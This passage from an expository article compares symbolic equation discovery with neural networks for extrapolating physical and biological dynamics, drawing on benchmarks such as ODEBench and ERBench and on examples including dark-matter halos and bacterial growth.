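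A small loop was the most misleading case. When the group removed every true term from SINDy's list of candidate terms, the resulting equation still predicted held-out data with an R² of 1.00 on two of five trajectories. Held-out data from the same small loop cannot show that an equation is wrong outside it.

### What networks do far from their data

The ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs zero on one side of a threshold and increases linearly on the other. A network has finitely many such units, so its output eventually stops bending as the input moves away from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that along any direction from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. The proof assumes an extremely wide network trained in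 tiny steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the output became almost straight immediately outside the training range.

Suppose a network has learned the force −x³ of a stiffening spring for stretches up to 2, and beyond that it extends the force in a straight line with the slope it had at 2. At a stretch of 4, it predicts a force of −32, but the true force is −64. The simulated mass will swing too far and too slowly.

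Networks with other units fail differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which level off, the output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, which are common in transformers, the output at x = 200 was about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. They also cite evidence that the predictions of networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant near the average training answer. Such a prediction is harder to recognise as wrong than one that grows without bound.

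Some networks do extrapolate well. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can learn a linear law everywhere if the training data surround the origin. They also found that a two-layer network with squaring units extrapolated well on a quadratic function, while a four-layer one did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Equation learners use the same idea of matching the units to the law when they build sines and products into the network. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) suggests combining symbolic and neural models.

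### New starting points and later times

A forecast can run far beyond the training period without reaching states unlike those in the training data. Ioannou and colleagues trained a neural ODE on a pole hinged to a cart, using the first second of motion from 35 starting states. The model then predicted five seconds of motion from a new starting state. Friction gradually reduces the swing, so the later states were probably similar to ones in the training data.

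They trained another network on starting states inside a rectangle of angles and speeds, then tested it on starting states outside. Errors in some regions outside the rectangle were as low as those inside, mostly where the new starting state lay on a path that training trajectories also followed. They conclude that neural ODEs can extrapolate to trajectories that are dynamically similar to the training ones. But the training trajectories also left the rectangle, so some of these tests were closer to interpolation.

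In a harder test, using the bacterial model, a network trained only on two switches to a richer nutrient predicted a switch from a richer nutrient to a poorer one with errors below 5%. Every experiment ended with the same nutrient, so the vector field was the same throughout. Networks trained on just the first hour of twelve switches predicted all eight hours about equally well whether they were given 5 or 100 measurements an hour. For this system, varied conditions seem to matter more than dense sampling.

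### Does the formula extrapolate better?

The best-known evidence that it can is the dark-matter study by Cranmer and colleagues. They trained a graph network on 215,854 simulated halos, which are clumps of dark matter, to predict each halo's overdensity δ. This measures how much denser the halo's surroundings are than average, and δ = 1 means twice the average. The formula they extracted was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

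Here M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. An extrapolation test repeated the whole procedure without the halos whose δ was above 1, about a fifth of the total. The search returned an equation of the same form.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

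The network was more accurate than the formula on the training halos, but outside them its error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only 10%. Nothing in this problem changes over time, so the result is only indirect evidence about differential equations. The researchers refitted the constants to the training halos instead of taking them from the network, so the network supplied only the formula's form. They did not test the standard hand-designed formula the same way. Some of the stability may come from having just seven constants, whether or not the form is right.

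The equation also extrapolated better in some dynamical tests, including the logistic example and new trajectories of the Lorenz system. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared equations and networks more systematically in *ALDER*, a system in which a language model proposes equations and new experiments test them. They fitted an equation and a network to the same simulated data, then tested both on a different range. When the equation had all the terms it needed, its normalised squared error was 0.00004, compared with 0.011 for the network. When they left out one smooth term from the equation, its error rose to 0.217, about 16 times the network's 0.013.

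With the term missing, Cao and colleagues got the lowest error, 0.0038, by training a second network to correct the incomplete equation. The same kind of correction made the complete equation's error about eight times as large, so it is worth adding only if there is evidence that something is missing.

### When a formula does worse

Another of their tests shows how much the form matters. The models predicted how far a door handle moves, given the angles of the hinge and the latch. They fitted the models to hinge angles up to 37 degrees and tested them beyond 52 degrees.

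| Model | Error inside the range (cm) | Error outside (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.05 | 10.5 |
| Linear formula | 0.81 | 11.7 |
| Third-order polynomial from SINDy | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Sines and cosines of each angle, added | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| Formula proposed by the language model | 0.05 | 0.34 |

In the language model's formula, the latch rotates with the hinge, as it does in the real geometry. The polynomial was more accurate than this formula inside the training range but over four times worse outside it. The polynomial still beat the network by a wide margin, so a formula with the wrong form is not always worse than a network.

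Fractions can fail more dramatically, because their denominators can reach zero. For the second bacterial equation, PySR also returned

dφ/dt = (χ − φ)/(0.973 − χ)

In the data, χ is well below 0.973, and this formula matched the network's output better than the true form did. But χ is a fraction of protein production, so it could in principle approach 1. Near 0.973 the formula would predict an enormous rate of change, and above 0.973 the rate would have the wrong sign.

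Exponentials can be just as dangerous. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions e^(0.1x) and 1 + 0.1x + 0.005x² differ by less than 0.0002. At x = 100 the first is about 22,000 and the second is 61. If the true law is the polynomial, choosing the exponential gives a prediction about 360 times too large, while a ReLU network would continue in a straight line. Choosing a polynomial when the true law is exponential can also fail. In *ERBench*, a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling later predicts temperatures below room temperature.

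Even a correct equation can stop applying when conditions change. The 3.78 in the first bacterial equation measures the quality of the new nutrient, which was the same in every experiment. With a nutrient of quality 5.95 and φ = 0.213, the supply of amino acids would be 2.01, but the equation with the recovered constants would give about 1.27. Neither fitting a formula nor training a network could recover the effect of nutrient quality from data with only one new nutrient.

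The choice of states to query also affects how the formula extrapolates. Kötz and colleagues sample the neural ODE beyond its training data because they need the formula to match the network everywhere. A researcher looking for the underlying law should stay close to the measurements instead, but a formula that matches the network there may not match it elsewhere. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) reports formulas that agreed with a trained network on familiar data but differed from it on unfamiliar spin configurations.

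### Scoring the equation separately from the forecast

A benchmark that measures only prediction error misses these problems unless its test data expose them. For ODEBench, the collection of 63 simulated systems, Cao and colleagues therefore report both how many systems were forecast accurately and how many had their equations recovered correctly. A forecast counts as accurate if its normalised squared error is at most one millionth on the original trajectory, from a new starting point and at later times. A system's equations count as correct only if all of them match the reference.

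| Method | Systems forecast accurately | Systems with correct equations |
|---|---|---|
| ALDER | 58 | 59 |
| Language model alone | 51 | 47 |
| LLM-SR | 39 | 35 |
| Operon | 39 | 14 |
| SINDy | 33 | 16 |
| LLM-ODE | 20 | 3 |
| PySR | 11 | 8 |

LLM-SR, which uses a language model to propose formulas, and Operon, an evolutionary search, were equally good at forecasting, but LLM-SR found the correct equations more than twice as often. A formula can evidently forecast to within about 0.1%, even from a new starting point, and still not be the correct equation.

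The high scores for language models warrant some caution. ODEBench is public and contains many well-known equations, so a model may reproduce some of them from its training data. All the methods also received exact derivatives.

Cao and colleagues tested how forecasts of 12 systems change without exact derivatives. A language model working from fixed data forecast six systems accurately with exact derivatives, three with finite differences of clean data, one with 0.1% noise and none with 1% noise. SINDy forecast one system accurately with exact derivatives and none without them, and PySR forecast none in any condition. Cao and colleagues used no smoothing, and their accuracy threshold is so strict that an equation of the right form with slightly wrong constants would fail, so the test measures precision more than recovery of the form.

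*ERBench* reduces the risk of memorisation by keeping its 1,000 test formulas secret. PySR recovered 29% of them, the next best method 5%, and three others essentially none. On a public set of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all those with up to three operations and almost none with more than 13. *ERBench* concludes that complexity limits PySR more than moderate noise does. However, its formulas are static, and it accepts answers with a wrong overall factor or a wrong added constant. In a differential equation, a wrong factor changes the speed of the motion, and a wrong constant can move the rest point.

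*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) instead measures errors inside and outside the training range. This is a better test than held-out data from the same range, but it can still fail to reveal a missing term, such as the logarithm in x² + log x, which matters less as x grows. A recent review, *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), describes a shift towards noisy and partial data from real systems, where nobody can count how many recovered terms are correct. None of these tests used ODEBench or *ERBench* to compare direct search with search through a trained network.

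### Formulas that fit but have no physical reading

For the first bacterial equation, the search on the noisy network's output also returned a longer formula, which simplifies to

dψ/dt = 1.74 − 4.00φ − 0.69λ − 0.69χ

Its squared error against the network is a tenth that of 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ, the formula closest to the true structure. It is also easy to read, but its implications are wrong. Making a given mass of protein uses the same mass of amino acids, so the coefficient of λ should be 1. The formula also implies that amino acids disappear in proportion to χ, which is not in the true equation.

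Checking units can expose some errors of this kind. In the high-scoring formula (1.133 + χ)(χ − φ), the first bracket replaces λ, which is a rate per hour. But χ is a fraction with no units, so it can be added to a rate only if it is multiplied by a hidden factor of one per hour. Ioannou and colleagues suggest building such checks into the search.

Some formulas are too tangled for this kind of inspection. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists one that PySR produced for a test problem:

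(0.56 − 0.59x₀²) / sinh(sinh(cosh(e^(sinh(6.28x₁)))))

The denominator is about 4.6 at x₁ = 0 and more than 40 million at x₁ = 0.1, so the nested functions act as a switch that turns the output off. A reader has to plug in numbers to discover this, and could do the same with a network.

Long formulas are still useful because they can run quickly and a specialist can sometimes explain part of one. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby and massive halos count for more in their dark-matter formula, but left its other differences from the hand-designed formula for later study. Even a wrong formula can be useful if it is short enough to criticise. A biologist who saw 0.69λ could object that the amino acids do not add up, which nobody could tell from the network's weights.
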